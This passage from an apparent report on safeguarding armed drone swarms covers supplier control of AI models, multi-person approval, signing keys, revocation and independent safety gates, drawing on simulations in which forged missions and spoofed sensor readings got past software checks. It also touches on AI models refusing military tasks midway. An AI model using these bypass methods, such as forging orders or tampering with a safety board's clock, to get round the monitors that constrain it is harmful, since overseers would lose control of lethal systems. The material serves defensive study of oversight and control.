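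Both positions have merit. A company may know better than its customers where its model is unreliable, and may reasonably decline to sell it for killing people without human approval. A government answers for what its forces do, and it can't plan an operation around software that may refuse a task halfway through. Wei and Shu describe a dispute over permitted uses, and don't report that Anthropic altered or withdrew a model during an operation. They say Claude was used in intelligence and defence work, but don't say that it directed drones.

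If a model picked out targets for a swarm, its supplier could in principle have more power than a satellite company, because an update could change which objects the drones treated as howitzers. That would be closer to commanding the weapons than anything SpaceX is reported to have done.

### Replaceable models under state control

Wei and Shu propose that armed forces treat commercial models as parts they can swap. They want the state to keep what they call decision sovereignty, which means control over six things:

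- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles each task
- when a model changes version
- what the system refuses to do or refers upwards
- the records
- the final approval

They list several ways a supplier could weaken that control without bad intent. It could build its own restrictions into the model, update the model at an awkward time, withdraw it, or leave the customer unable to work out why the model refused something. Officers may also get used to the supplier's limits and start planning around them.

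In Wei and Shu's design, models produce advice in a standard format and cannot issue commands. Software that the state owns checks the advice, sends it to a person and records the result, and nothing consequential happens until an authorised person approves it. If a supplier withdraws, the state switches to another model or works in a reduced mode. Wei and Shu acknowledge that their argument is conceptual and report no test of it.

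The proposal deals well with a sudden withdrawal or an unwanted update, because the state holds its own copy of the model and decides when to change it. An update can't alter which targets the swarm recognises unless the state installs it. The American Fury jet switched software in mid-flight, which suggests that changing suppliers is technically possible, at least for navigation.

Replacing a target-recognition model would be harder. Two models could output "howitzer, 90% confidence" in the same format and still make different mistakes, so the state would have to test the replacement before using it. Testing might take weeks in the middle of a war, unless the state had kept a tested spare. Freezing a version may also leave the state without fixes for known flaws.

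The design also suits a headquarters better than a drone, because a staff officer can review a recommendation at headquarters, but no one can review one made on a drone that has lost its link. Replaceable models would not have helped Ukraine in October either, because the failure was in the link. Ukraine would need a second communications network to deal with that, and a Ukrainian company is developing one.

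State control also removes whatever restraint the supplier provided. If an army can replace any model that refuses an order, a general planning a coup can do the same. This is a strong reason to require more than one person to approve any change to a model or its limits.

### How close has anyone come to hijacking a swarm?

War on the Rocks' *Drones of Mass Destruction*, by Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, warns that adversaries may try to hijack a swarm by hacking it or feeding it false information. To turn that into a mass attack, an outsider would have to do three things:

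1. Reach a system that communicates with many drones.
2. Make the drones accept an order to attack targets that the outsider chose.
3. Keep the drones' owners from stopping them in time.

Outsiders have managed versions of the first and third. The firmware intruders reached a network that served hundreds of centres, and Starshield's drones lost contact with their operators along the whole front. No case here includes the second. Nobody has publicly shown an outsider making even one armed military drone, let alone a swarm, accept an attack order and strike a target the outsider chose.

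A successful takeover might not become public, because armies rarely admit to intrusions and an intruder who could command an enemy's weapons would want to keep that secret until they needed to use it. There have also been very few real swarms to attack. Still, Russia and Ukraine have had years of war and strong incentives to take control of each other's drones, and the publicly known incidents involve jamming, diversion and blocked updates. That is fairly good evidence that commanding a weapon is much harder than interfering with it.

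For an army buying a swarm today, the most likely problems are therefore losing contact with it or having it go off course. Hijacking is less likely on this evidence, but a single success could do far more harm, so it still justifies expensive precautions. Much of the difficulty of hijacking is in getting the drones to accept a false order, and an outsider who obtained a valid signing key might manage that without tampering with the drones.

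## Who must agree before the engagement mode can change?

A stolen signing key is much less dangerous if no single key can widen the range of targets a swarm may attack. Armed forces adopted this principle for nuclear weapons decades ago, using coded locks and a rule that two people must act together. A drone swarm can use the same principle, but most of the nuclear equipment would not suit it, and a second approver adds less safety than a simple calculation would suggest.

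### Protecting a single approval

Drones have to check who sent a command before anyone counts approvals, but many do little to verify the sender. MAVLink, a common protocol for sending commands to drones, offers only optional message signing and no encryption in its most widely used configuration, according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026).

In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated two aircraft and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast. The software required a supervisor's authorisation, and no mission started in any of the 20 runs in which the supervisor refused. But the simulated network did not authenticate its messages. When the researchers inserted a forged mission after the authorisation step, the software accepted it and sent an aircraft towards a building every time, though a separate safety check kept the aircraft from hitting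 the wall. Each drone therefore needs to check the approver's signature itself rather than rely on an earlier program's check.

If the console and the drones all use the same secret key to sign and check orders, an enemy who extracts it from a captured drone can sign orders to the rest. Public-key signatures avoid this because the approver holds the private key that makes signatures, and the drones hold only a public key that checks them. An enemy could use the key from a captured drone to recognise a genuine order, but not to sign one.

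Approvers should keep their private keys in protected hardware, such as a token that signs messages without revealing the key. An intruder who took over the console could still misuse the token while it was plugged in, but couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere. A token with its own screen would be better, because it could display the target class, area and number of weapons, so the approver would not have to trust the console's display.

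Drones also have private keys, which prove their identity. *Security, Privacy and Safety Evaluation of Dynamic and Static Fleets of Drones* (Akram, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2017) describes a proposal to put a secure chip in every drone of a fleet to guard against highly capable attackers, including those who capture a drone. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) goes further and proposes that a programmable chip enforce the approval step, so that software could not skip it. This design is still a concept, without a complete prototype.

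None of this restrains an approver whose credential permits too much. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires. The captain's signature, for example, works only for howitzers in the woodland. She could bypass that restriction if she could edit it, so someone else should set the target class, the area and the cap per approval, and she should approve attacks only within those limits.

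An administrator who could issue approvers' credentials without a second person's consent could invent two approvers and approve an attack under both names. Enrolling an approver should therefore require as many people as releasing a weapon.

If credentials expire at the end of each shift, a thief can't use a stolen one after the shift ends, even if nobody notices the theft. Expiry doesn't stop a thief who acts within the hour, and approvers can't get new credentials if jamming cuts them off from the issuing server.

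A tamper-evident log helps investigators afterwards. Each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must recompute the codes in all the later ones, and a copy of the latest code kept elsewhere will expose the change. In the coastal simulation, investigators could trace each vehicle's task back to the supervisor who authorised it and the sensor readings behind it. The US Army's NGC2 prototype reportedly kept no record of what its users did. A log may deter an insider who expects to be caught, but if a thief used the captain's token, the log would record the action under her name.

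### Locks and keys for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, writes that it is meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's allies. The allies were the original reason for the locks. In the early 1960s the United States was placing nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the deliveries until plans for the locks were under way. Officials worried about "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In March 1963 the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme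 ahead of almost everything else.

The two-person rule forbids anyone from carrying out a critical step alone. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

The lock and the two-person rule guard against different dangers. If enemy troops overrun a base and hold every officer there at gunpoint, the two-person rule does little to stop them, but the code that opens the lock is somewhere else. The rule works best against one officer who is disturbed, bribed or mistaken, and it fails if two officers conspire. Officials expected to need both safeguards, since the US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes the locks as "supplements to the administrative controls".

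Neither safeguard restrains the person at the top. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the two-person rule governs only those who carry out the order. The same arrangement in an army would do little to stop a general from ordering a swarm to attack a crowd, unless his order also needed the agreement of someone he does not command.

Commanders who value readiness may also weaken a lock. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had set a launch code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that it would not delay a launch. Bellovin objected in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that Blair had confused permissive action links with other "use control systems". Even if Blair named the wrong device, drone units would also be tempted to weaken a lock that slowed them down, and two approvers who were tired of being woken might share their tokens.

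Most nuclear weapons safeguards would not suit a swarm. An elaborate lock adds little to the cost of a warhead, but it may cost more than a small attack drone. Warheads are also scarce and heavily guarded, while armies lose small drones in large numbers and their enemies take the wreckage apart. Missile crews sit in protected bunkers with several links to their commanders, but the people approving a change to a swarm's engagement mode might be a captain in a truck and a staff officer 40 kilometres away, trying to communicate through jamming.

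The decision is also more complicated for a swarm, because its limits may change several times during a flight, whereas a nuclear lock controls only whether one warhead can explode.

Unlocking before launch does transfer well to drone swarms. Two people can sign the limits on the ground over a cable, which nobody can jam, and the drones can carry the signed limits with them. Widening those limits in flight would need two new signatures. If jamming blocked either one, the drones would keep to the old limits until those limits expired.

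### How much does a second approver help?

Suppose two people must approve a change, and each person's credential has a 1% chance of being misused in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both credentials are misused is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, which is a hundred times lower than with one approver. But if the second credential has a 10% chance of being misused when the first one is, the chance is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. This is ten times lower than with one approver, but ten times higher than if the risks were independent.

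The chance of both failing together may be higher than 10%. An intruder who can break into one console can probably break into another of the same model. Two officers under the same general may both obey the same unlawful order. They may also be looking at the same false information. In another test, Borghoff and colleagues switched off the simulated sensors and fed in forged radar, radio and camera readings of a target that did not exist. The software confirmed the threat every time. It started a mission in all ten runs where the supervisor approved and in none of the ten where the supervisor refused.

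Human refusal was therefore the only thing that prevented a mission. But the supervisor in these tests was a program with a preset answer, so the tests are no evidence of how often a real person would notice the forgery. A second person reading the same screen would probably make the same mistake. A better choice would be someone with a different type of console, a different commander and, if possible, a separate source of information, such as a patrol that can see the woodland.

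Requiring a second approver also makes it harder to get approval at all. If each person is reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others, two of two will be available only 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Adding a third person and accepting any two signatures solves most of that problem:

| Who must approve | Approval available | Chance in a year that enough credentials are misused |
|---|---|---|
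| One person | 95% | 1% |
| Two of two | 90.25% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% |

The misuse risk roughly triples because three people form three pairs, and a thief needs only one pair. If each pair had the 10% chance of failing together, the risk could be as high as 0.3%. A two-of-three rule still looks better for most units. Under a two-of-two rule, nearly one request in ten would fail because somebody was out of contact, and a unit that often has that problem will look for ways around the rule.

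The availability figures are optimistic under jamming because one jammer can cut off several approvers at once, just as it can block repeated recalls. If a jammer cuts off all three approvers 3% of the time, approval can't be available more than 97% of the time under any rule. The third approver is most useful on a different link from the other two.

Each drone should check for itself that two people have approved the change. If a console collected the two approvals and then signed the order with a single key, anyone who controlled the console could skip the approvers. Each drone could check two separate signatures, or the army could use a threshold signature, in which the signing key is split into three shares and any two can produce a valid signature. A threshold signature suits a slow radio link because the drones receive and check only one signature. But it may not show which two people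 took part, so the consoles have to record that separately.

Both people must also sign the same numbered order. Otherwise somebody might combine an approval for one target with an approval for another, or use the same pair of approvals twice. In the coastal simulation, an authorisation lasted 15 seconds and could release repeated missions against its target. An early version of the software treated each repeat as a new mission and sent both aircraft after the same intruder, and they collided.

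### Admitting and expelling allied drones

Drones also need a way to check whether a signer is authorized. This is fairly simple in what Akram and colleagues call a static fleet, where the same drones stay together for the whole mission, because staff can load one list of keys beforehand. It is harder in a dynamic fleet, where drones join and leave, and harder still when the drones come from several countries.

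Lassfolk and Kari (2025), in *Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms*, describe how allied drones that have never met could recognise each other. They rely on certificates, which are signed statements that a particular key belongs to a particular device. Before the mission, the depot loads each drone with its own certificate and a list of the issuers that it should trust, including those of allied countries. Every message the drone sends then carries its certificate, the time and a signature. The receiver makes four checks, with the most demanding computation last:

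1. It trusts the issuer of the certificate.
2. The message is recent.
3. The certificate is genuine and in date.
4. The signature matches the message.

The receiver does not have to contact headquarters, or even transmit. A valuable drone can listen without transmitting until it finds a cheap friendly drone to relay its messages. Lassfolk and Kari cite earlier implementations in which this kind of information added roughly 13% to 27% to messages of 500 to 1,000 bytes. They set out the method in pseudocode and do not report a flight test.

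The same two researchers have proposed a two-layer trust model for bringing drones into a coalition swarm. According to Borghoff and colleagues, that model governs whether a drone may enter the swarm and exchange information, whereas their own work addresses how information and authorisations lead to physical action. The distinction matters for an armed swarm because a civilian drone that relays messages may need to join the network, but nobody should be able to use its certificate to approve an attack. The coalition could issue a separate type of certificate to people who may approve attacks, and the drones could reject a release order signed with any other type.

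Civilian drones also pose a handover problem. *Civilian-military asset handover* (Ödling, Listou and colleagues, 2026) describes the secure transfer of drones from a civilian operator to a military one, and back, as an unsolved challenge.

Allies also have to decide how far to trust the parties their allies trust. In a hierarchy of certificates, one root authority vouches for the others, which is simple but creates a single point of failure. *An Approach for Decentralized Authentication in Networks of UAVs* (Jäger and Aßmuth, 2024) proposes that members of a civilian drone network vouch for each other directly and state how long a chain of trust they will accept. If A accepts chains of three links that start with B, but B accepts only one link that starts with C, then A cannot trust D through C. The proposal is untested, but the principle would suit a coalition, because a country may trust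 its ally's drones without trusting every contractor the ally has hired. For the power to approve attacks, one link is probably enough, with each country naming its approvers directly.

Expelling a member is much harder than admitting one. Lassfolk and Kari suggest short-lived certificates or a blacklist, but leave open who could add a name to the blacklist and how to distribute it during a mission. Frequent updates would use battery power and require more radio transmissions, which an enemy might detect.

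Suppose a thief steals an approver's token, the unit reports the theft at 10:00, and the certificate is valid until 18:00. If 95 of 100 drones receive the revocation, the other five will accept the thief's signature for up to eight more hours, or until they land. With one-hour certificates, the danger would end by 11:00, but jamming for an hour could leave every honest approver without a valid certificate. Requiring two signatures helps because even the five drones that missed the revocation would not attack on the thief's signature alone.

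Short-lived credentials are also inconvenient for equipment that may wait in a depot for years. A sensible compromise would be to give each drone a long-lived certificate that proves its identity and, just before launch, a short-lived list of the people whose orders it should accept on that mission. A stolen token would then be useless for any later mission, as long as someone had reported the theft by then.

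If a swarm is on weapons free, expelling an ally by cancelling its certificate could make that ally's aircraft a target. In that mode, the revocation is a releasing override, even though it looks like a security precaution. The drones should ignore an expelled member's messages without treating it as an enemy.

*Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025) combines signatures with a trust score based on how many good and bad actions others have observed each drone take. In the simplest form, a drone with 98 good actions and 2 bad ones would score 0.98. This could help to isolate a faulty drone, but an intruder could keep an excellent score by behaving perfectly until a critical moment, so good behaviour should never earn a drone or a person the right to approve attacks.

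Much of this would be new to most drone fleets. The research agenda *Computing on the Fly* (2026) still lists key infrastructure that works for large numbers of drones as something the field needs to establish.

### One person to stop, several to release

The same three people could have different powers over a swarm depending on the direction of the change. If any one of them may stop it and any two must agree to release it, the earlier assumptions give these results:

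| Command | People needed | Available | Chance of misuse in a year, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any one of three | 99.99% | 3% |
| Release | Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% |

The swarm is about a hundred times more vulnerable to a false stop than to a false release. This is reasonable for most attacks, because a false release usually does far more harm. Engineers make a similar choice for flight safety. In *Guarded Swarms* (2026), any one of several independent circuits can veto an unsafe command.

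The higher threshold has to apply to every releasing override, such as a restart, a higher cap or a new target-recognition model. It should also apply to removing anyone's power to stop the swarm, because a general planning a coup would probably try that first.

The rule is hardest to apply in urgent self-defence, because two people take longer to agree than one. In the coastal simulation, a threat remained valid for about 18 seconds after the first confirmation. Authorisations given within 10 seconds of that confirmation always worked, and those given after 20 seconds never did. Two approvers who took 10 seconds each would have been too late if they had acted in turn, but in time if the software had prompted them both at once. A real raid might allow less time than the simulation did.

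Nuclear planners dealt with urgency by giving some permission in advance. In the early 1960s, senior American commanders held presidential instructions that allowed them to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence that U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). If American leaders gave advance permission for nuclear weapons, it would be unrealistic to expect an air-defence unit under drone attack to wait for a second signature.

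Two of a swarm's approvers could do something similar on a smaller scale by approving a defensive mode for the next four hours, limited to 20 interceptors and to objects flying towards the base through closed airspace. One officer could then switch it on when a raid began. Someone misusing a single credential could also start an attack, so this is acceptable only if a false start would do little harm. In closed airspace a false start might waste 20 interceptors, but near an airport it could bring down an airliner, so the unit should keep the two-person rule there.

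Advance approval works badly for a patrol under fire from a farmhouse, because nobody could have described that farmhouse beforehand without including every other one in the valley. If two of three approvers must agree, the patrol would fail to get an answer less than one time in a hundred, and it could still call on mortars or piloted drones, whose crews can ask questions. Even so, some soldiers may die because a second approver does not respond. The alternative is an emergency exception that any one person can invoke, but a thief with a stolen token would then claim an emergency.

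False stops need their own precautions. A stop command should carry a signature, and each credential should work only on swarms that its holder has some responsibility for. The stop should last until two people agree to lift it. If someone keeps using a credential to send stops for no good reason, two other people can revoke it and then restart the swarm. That would take a few minutes, which might be long enough for an enemy to take advantage of the stop.

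An enemy may be able to stop a swarm without a credential. Borghoff and colleagues held the clock of a simulated vehicle's safety board at zero, and the board vetoed every command in all ten runs even though the sensors were working properly. Signature checks would not have prevented this. The researchers recommend giving the board an independent timer that intruders cannot alter.

The argument for letting one person stop all engagements is weakest in air defence. During a missile raid on a city, wrongly stopping the defence could kill far more people than wrongly allowing it to fire into closed airspace. An army might reasonably let any one officer stop a single engagement, for example if the target looks like an airliner, but require two officers to shut down the whole defence.

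## What can stop an unauthorised command that has been accepted?

Signatures and second approvers protect a swarm only if each drone's software enforces them. An intruder who took over that software could skip the checks, and an order signed with two stolen keys would pass them. In either case, the last safeguard against the attack would be an independent gate between the mission software and the motors or weapon, which the mission software cannot bypass. Some crewed fighter jets already carry a related safeguard.

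### A simple check on complex software

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, ordered him by radio three times to recover. During the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

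*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce runtime assurance, in which a simple, separately built check limits what a pilot or a complex program can make a vehicle do. A monitor watches the vehicle's state and the commands it receives. It lets safe commands through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones, often with a command from a backup controller. The F-16's backup controller has only one manoeuvre, levelling the wings and pulling up.

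The monitor has to act before the drone breaks a rule, because a drone flying at full speed one metre from a wall no longer has room to stop. If the drone can brake at a constant rate *a*, its speed at distance *d* from the wall must not exceed √(2*ad*). A drone that needs 4 metres to stop from 5 metres a second needs 16 metres to stop from 10 metres a second, so when the speed doubles, the monitor must intervene four times as far from the wall.

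This approach is attractive because engineers only have to verify the small check thoroughly, and they don't have to repeat that work whenever they update the complex software. That would suit a swarm whose target-recognition model changes every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some reason to trust the complex software itself.

For a drone that drops bombs, the backup is easy, because the gate can block the release. A drone that is itself the bomb is harder to stop safely. If the gate only kept the warhead from exploding, the drone might still dive into a building, so the gate would have to act while the drone still had room to turn away.

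### Software, hardware and fixed limits

Many commercial drones have a geofence, which keeps them out of forbidden areas. According to *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, the geofence typically runs on the same processor as the autopilot. This adds no weight and makes updates easy, but a fault or an intruder that disables the autopilot may disable the geofence too.

Their alternative, developed at NASA, is a separate box called Safeguard. Before the flight, the operator loads the area where the drone must stay and any areas it must avoid. During the flight, the box calculates how far the drone could travel after an emergency shutdown and leaves at least that much distance before the boundary. As the drone approaches this limit, the box warns the autopilot, which can turn the drone away. If the drone keeps going, the box uses a separate connection to cut the motors or open a parachute.

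In one test, an eight-rotor drone turned back from a forbidden zone three times after warnings. In another, the researchers simulated a failed autopilot that did not respond to warnings, and Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone reached the zone.

Designers have to decide both where the check runs and who can change its limits:

| Design | What an intruder in the mission software could do | Main drawback |
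|---|---|---|
| Check inside the mission software | Disable it or ignore it | It offers little protection against an intruder |
| Separate hardware, with limits that staff can change in flight | Send it false limits or false sensor readings | It adds weight and must check signatures itself |
| Separate hardware, with limits fixed before launch | Send it false readings if it shares the drone's sensors | Staff can't adapt the limits, and a mistake in them lasts the whole flight |

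An army could combine the last two designs. In the howitzer illustration, the gate could have a fixed outer boundary around the brigade's sector, with the smaller permitted area inside it. Approvers could move the smaller area during the flight with the necessary signatures. A thief who stole all their keys could then redirect the attack within the sector, but not to a city behind it. The outer boundary would not help if the thief had altered it before launch.

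A separate box can also miscalculate its position. Young and colleagues considered satellite navigation too unreliable for a safety-critical limit, so they added a second positioning system that used ground transmitters. An army could hardly install those behind enemy lines, so it would need another independent source of position data, such as the terrain matching that Russia's V2U uses.

### The Guarded Swarms simulation

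The coastal simulation by Borghoff and colleagues tested both the approval step and an independent gate. Real autopilot software controlled two simulated quadcopters and a ground vehicle, which had to intercept and observe a small intruding drone coming in from the sea at 6 metres a second. The simulation included no weapons.

Before a mission could start, radar and radio readings within three seconds of each other both had to indicate a possible drone. A camera then had to confirm it within another three-second window. Finally, a supervisor had to give the 15-second approval, which covered only that target. The software started a mission in all 20 normal runs, where the evidence was good and approval was prompt.

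The researchers then removed one requirement at a time:

| Problem | Where the software stopped | Missions started |
|---|---|---|
| The radio readings indicated civilian traffic, in conflict with the radar | It did not identify a possible target | 0 of 20 |
| The camera's confirmation arrived too late | It did not confirm the threat | 0 of 20 |
| The supervisor refused | It confirmed the threat but did not respond | 0 of 20 |

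No mission formed in any of the 60 runs. Each problem had only 20 runs, so the 95% interval for each failure rate is 0 to 16.1%. Based on the counts alone, the true rate could still be about one failure in six attempts. More runs would narrow the interval but add little evidence about other situations, because the intruder flew the same path each time.

The late approvals mentioned in the previous section failed because the threat had expired. The camera could see the intruder for about 8.5 seconds, and each confirmation remained valid for 10 seconds, so the supervisor had about 18.5 seconds to respond. Missions started in all 20 runs at each delay of 0, 5 and 10 seconds, and in none of the 20 runs at 20 seconds. Borghoff and colleagues recommend setting the validity period according to how long people are likely to need. A longer period would give the supervisor more time to think, but would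 also permit a response based on older evidence.

The software could treat a threat as confirmed for slightly too long. It dated each confirmed threat from the moment it combined the readings, so a threat could remain valid for a full ten seconds even when it relied on a camera reading that was already two seconds old. The researchers say this is simple to fix by having the software carry forward the age of the oldest reading.

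These checks all run in the coordinating software, so they cannot stop an intruder who sends commands directly to the vehicles. Each simulated vehicle therefore had a safety board, a separate program that vetoed commands if it detected a nearby obstacle, excessive tilt, a low battery or an unsafe altitude.

At first, the board sent its veto to the vehicle's steering program, which was supposed to obey it. The researchers replaced this program with a compromised version that ignored the veto and flew an aircraft towards a building. They then repeated the test with an independent gate between the steering program and the autopilot, which passed on only commands the board had approved.

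| Who applied the veto | Runs ending in collision | Unsafe commands reaching the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| The compromised steering program | 10 of 10, at about 5 metres a second | About 18 per run |
| The independent gate | 0 of 10 | None |

The independent gate was the only difference between the two tests. The 95% interval for the collision rate was 72.2% to 100% without the gate and 0 to 27.8% with it, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The gate reduced collisions only when the steering program, which is responsible for obeying the veto, was compromised. In the forged-mission test described earlier, that program was intact, and there were no collisions with or without the gate.

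The gate stopped the aircraft about 6 metres from the building. The board vetoed commands when an obstacle was less than 10 metres away, and the aircraft needed about 4 metres to stop. The board's default threshold of 1.5 metres would have been far too short at that speed.

The board also depended on its clock. A clock held at zero grounded healthy vehicles, as the previous section described, but a clock frozen at a plausible time kept the board from detecting that its sensors had stopped sending data. In all ten bench tests of this fault, the board went on using the last readings and issued no veto. With a working clock, it detected the missing data after about five seconds. Even with the clock frozen, it could veto a command when a new reading showed an obstacle too close, because that check did not use the clock.

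A gate also can't prevent a collision with something its sensors don't detect. When the early version of the software sent both aircraft after the same intruder, their safety boards were running, but each had only a single forward-facing beam to detect obstacles. The aircraft approached each other from above, below and the side, and collided. The boards then detected the excessive tilt, but an order to hold position couldn't right an overturned quadcopter.

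### A safe flight can still carry out an unlawful attack

The gate ran on the same computer as the software it was checking. Borghoff and colleagues say that separate hardware would be needed to test whether the gate could survive an intruder who took over the whole computer. The gate and the software also shared a messaging system, which may have affected the timing. When the researchers tested the board on its own, it blocked every unsafe command in four of five runs and let through one of 400 in the other run.

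The team's intended design is a more independent hardware version, which Borghoff and colleagues describe in their earlier architecture paper. Analogue circuits between each vehicle's controller and its motors can limit thrust or block a command without running any software. *Guarded Swarms* claims that the circuits could act within microseconds, but leaves testing for future work.

The study used a scripted supervisor. It also generated its sensor readings from the intruder's known position, so they are a poor guide to how often real cameras and radars would mistake a civilian aircraft for a threat.

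For an armed swarm, the most serious limitation is that the gate checked only physical safety. If an intruder ordered a drone to fly to a crowd, hover at a safe height with a well-charged battery, and drop a bomb, every command could pass the board's checks. The study shows that an independent gate can stop a compromised program from crashing an aircraft into a building, but not that it would stop an unauthorised attack in which the drone flies safely.

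The obstacle check would also block some lawful attacks. A one-way attack drone has to fly into its target, so a board that always stopped it 6 metres short would make the weapon useless. The designers would have to relax the check during the final approach, and an intruder would try to relax it too. The board would therefore need a trustworthy way to confirm that an attack was authorised.

### What would a gate on weapon release have to check?

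Bomb racks already contain simple gates. *MIL-STD-2088B*, an American military standard, requires a safety interlock that returns to its safe position if the rack loses power or the intent to release the bomb is no longer present. A powered mechanism may hold the interlock in the armed position, but the interlock must not latch there. Arming the interlock must not by itself release the bomb.

The fuze, the device that sets off the warhead, can provide another check. SAE International's *AS5716A Standard Electrical and Logical Interface for Airborne Fuzing Systems* (2012) includes an electrical connection that lets a fuze monitor whether a release was intentional. On a one-way attack drone, which may have no bomb rack, the fuze is probably the best place for such a check.

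These safeguards are useful against vibration, a broken wire or an accidental release. But "intentional" in this context means that the aircraft sent the right signals, and compromised software might send them too. A gate against unauthorised attacks would have to compare the proposed release with the signed authorisation. Some parts of that comparison are much easier than others:

| What the gate would check | What it would need | Difficulty |
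|---|---|---|
| Whether the right people signed the order | Their public keys and a small processor | Fairly easy |
| Whether the time limit has passed | Its own timer | Fairly easy |
| Whether this drone has used its allowance | A count that survives a restart | Easy for one drone, harder for a shared allowance |
| Whether the weapon will land in the permitted area | An independent position source and a prediction of the weapon's path | Harder, especially under jamming |
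| Whether the target is of the right type and no civilians are nearby | Cameras and recognition software | Very hard to keep simple |

The area check must use the point where the weapon will land, not the drone's position. Ignoring wind and air resistance, a bomb released from 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds to fall. If the drone is flying at 15 metres a second, the bomb will land about 68 metres ahead of the release point. A gate that checked only the drone's position could approve a release inside the howitzer area even if the bomb would hit a house just beyond it.

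If the gate had to recognise the target, it would regain much of the complexity that runtime assurance is supposed to avoid. It would probably repeat the mission software's mistakes if it used the same recognition model, and engineers would have to verify and update a second model if it used a different one. It seems better for the gate to enforce the signatures and the limits on time, area and number of weapons, and for people and the mission software to remain responsible for identifying the target.

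Borghoff and colleagues make a similar compromise in their proposal for a programmable chip. The chip would check compact data such as a label, the sender's identity, a time and an expiry, while software would interpret what the data meant. The chip could block an order whose approval was missing or had expired, but it could not establish whether an object labelled "howitzer" was one. Making the chip programmable creates another risk, since anyone who could rewrite its rules could remove the approval step.

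A gate would be most useful against an intruder who controlled the mission software but lacked the approvers' keys. It could not stop a general whose order had all the required signatures and fell within the limits. A realistic test would give testers the intruder's level of control and ask them to attempt releases that were safe for the drone but outside the authorisation. They would also need to attempt many lawful releases and count how often the gate refused them.

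### Weight, price and false refusals

Safeguard gives a rough idea of how much a gate would weigh. According to Tech Briefs, a prototype weighed about one pound (450 grams) before engineers had optimised its hardware. Young and colleagues thought a rugged version could weigh 8 ounces (about 230 grams), measure 1 by 2 by 3 inches and draw 300 milliamps, which is little compared with what a drone's motors draw. That weight would take up about 11% of a 2-kilogram payload, but nearly half of a 500-gram one. A gate that checked only signatures, time and number of weapons could probably be lighter, because it wouldn't need its own positioning system.

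Young and colleagues give no price, though they aimed for one that would suit the civilian drone market. If a gate cost $200, for example, adding one to a $500 drone would raise the drone's price by 40%, so $50,000 would buy 71 drones instead of 100. An army that found this too expensive could put one gate on a launch box that holds 20 drones. That would prevent an unauthorised launch at a much lower cost per drone, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who took control of the drones in flight.

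False refusals could be a bigger obstacle than price. Auto GCAS's designers ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection.

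Drone crews might react in the same way. Suppose a gate wrongly refuses 1% of lawful releases, and each error is independent of the others. A unit that attempts 20 lawful releases has an 18% chance of at least one false refusal. If there are 10,000 lawful releases for every unauthorised attempt, the gate will produce about 100 false refusals for each unauthorised attempt it has a chance to stop. Crews would soon assume that every refusal was a fault and ask for a way around the gate.

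The bomb-rack standard already lets the buyer require a similar means of overriding the safety interlock. F-16 pilots can also switch off Auto GCAS, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this option helped them trust it. An off switch on a weapon gate would be much more dangerous, because anyone who could use it could remove the last barrier to an attack. It should need the same approvals as any other releasing override. A better way to win the crew's trust would be to show which check failed and let them try again once the problem is corrected, for example when the drone has a reliable position again.

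A weapon gate should also behave differently from Auto GCAS when its own equipment fails. Auto GCAS does not intervene if one of its supporting systems has failed, because it might otherwise fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. A weapon gate that did the same would let every attack through, so it should block the weapon's release instead. Wrongly blocking a release would usually mean a missed target, but many people could die if the drone were trying to intercept a missile. An army might therefore need duplicate gates on air-defence drones, with either gate able to approve a release. This would reduce the number of releases wrongly blocked, but an intruder would have to defeat only one of the two gates.

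## Can people supervise a swarm well enough to control it?

A gate can enforce a deadline or a boundary, but people still have to notice when a drone has misidentified an excavator as a howitzer. Even with a stop button, a supervisor may not be able to intervene in time. Before the attack ends, she has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do, and get a command to the right drone.

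Suppose a drone is 40 seconds from its target when a bus pulls up beside it. The supervisor takes 15 seconds to notice the bus, 10 to find out which drone is heading there and 10 to decide, which leaves 5 seconds for the stop command to arrive and take effect. If another alert distracts her for 10 seconds, she will press the stop button too late to save the people on the bus, even though the button works.

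An experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026), put participants in a similar position. They watched videos of drone flights and had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. In the last trial, every action led to a crash.

### Fifty attacks in a minute

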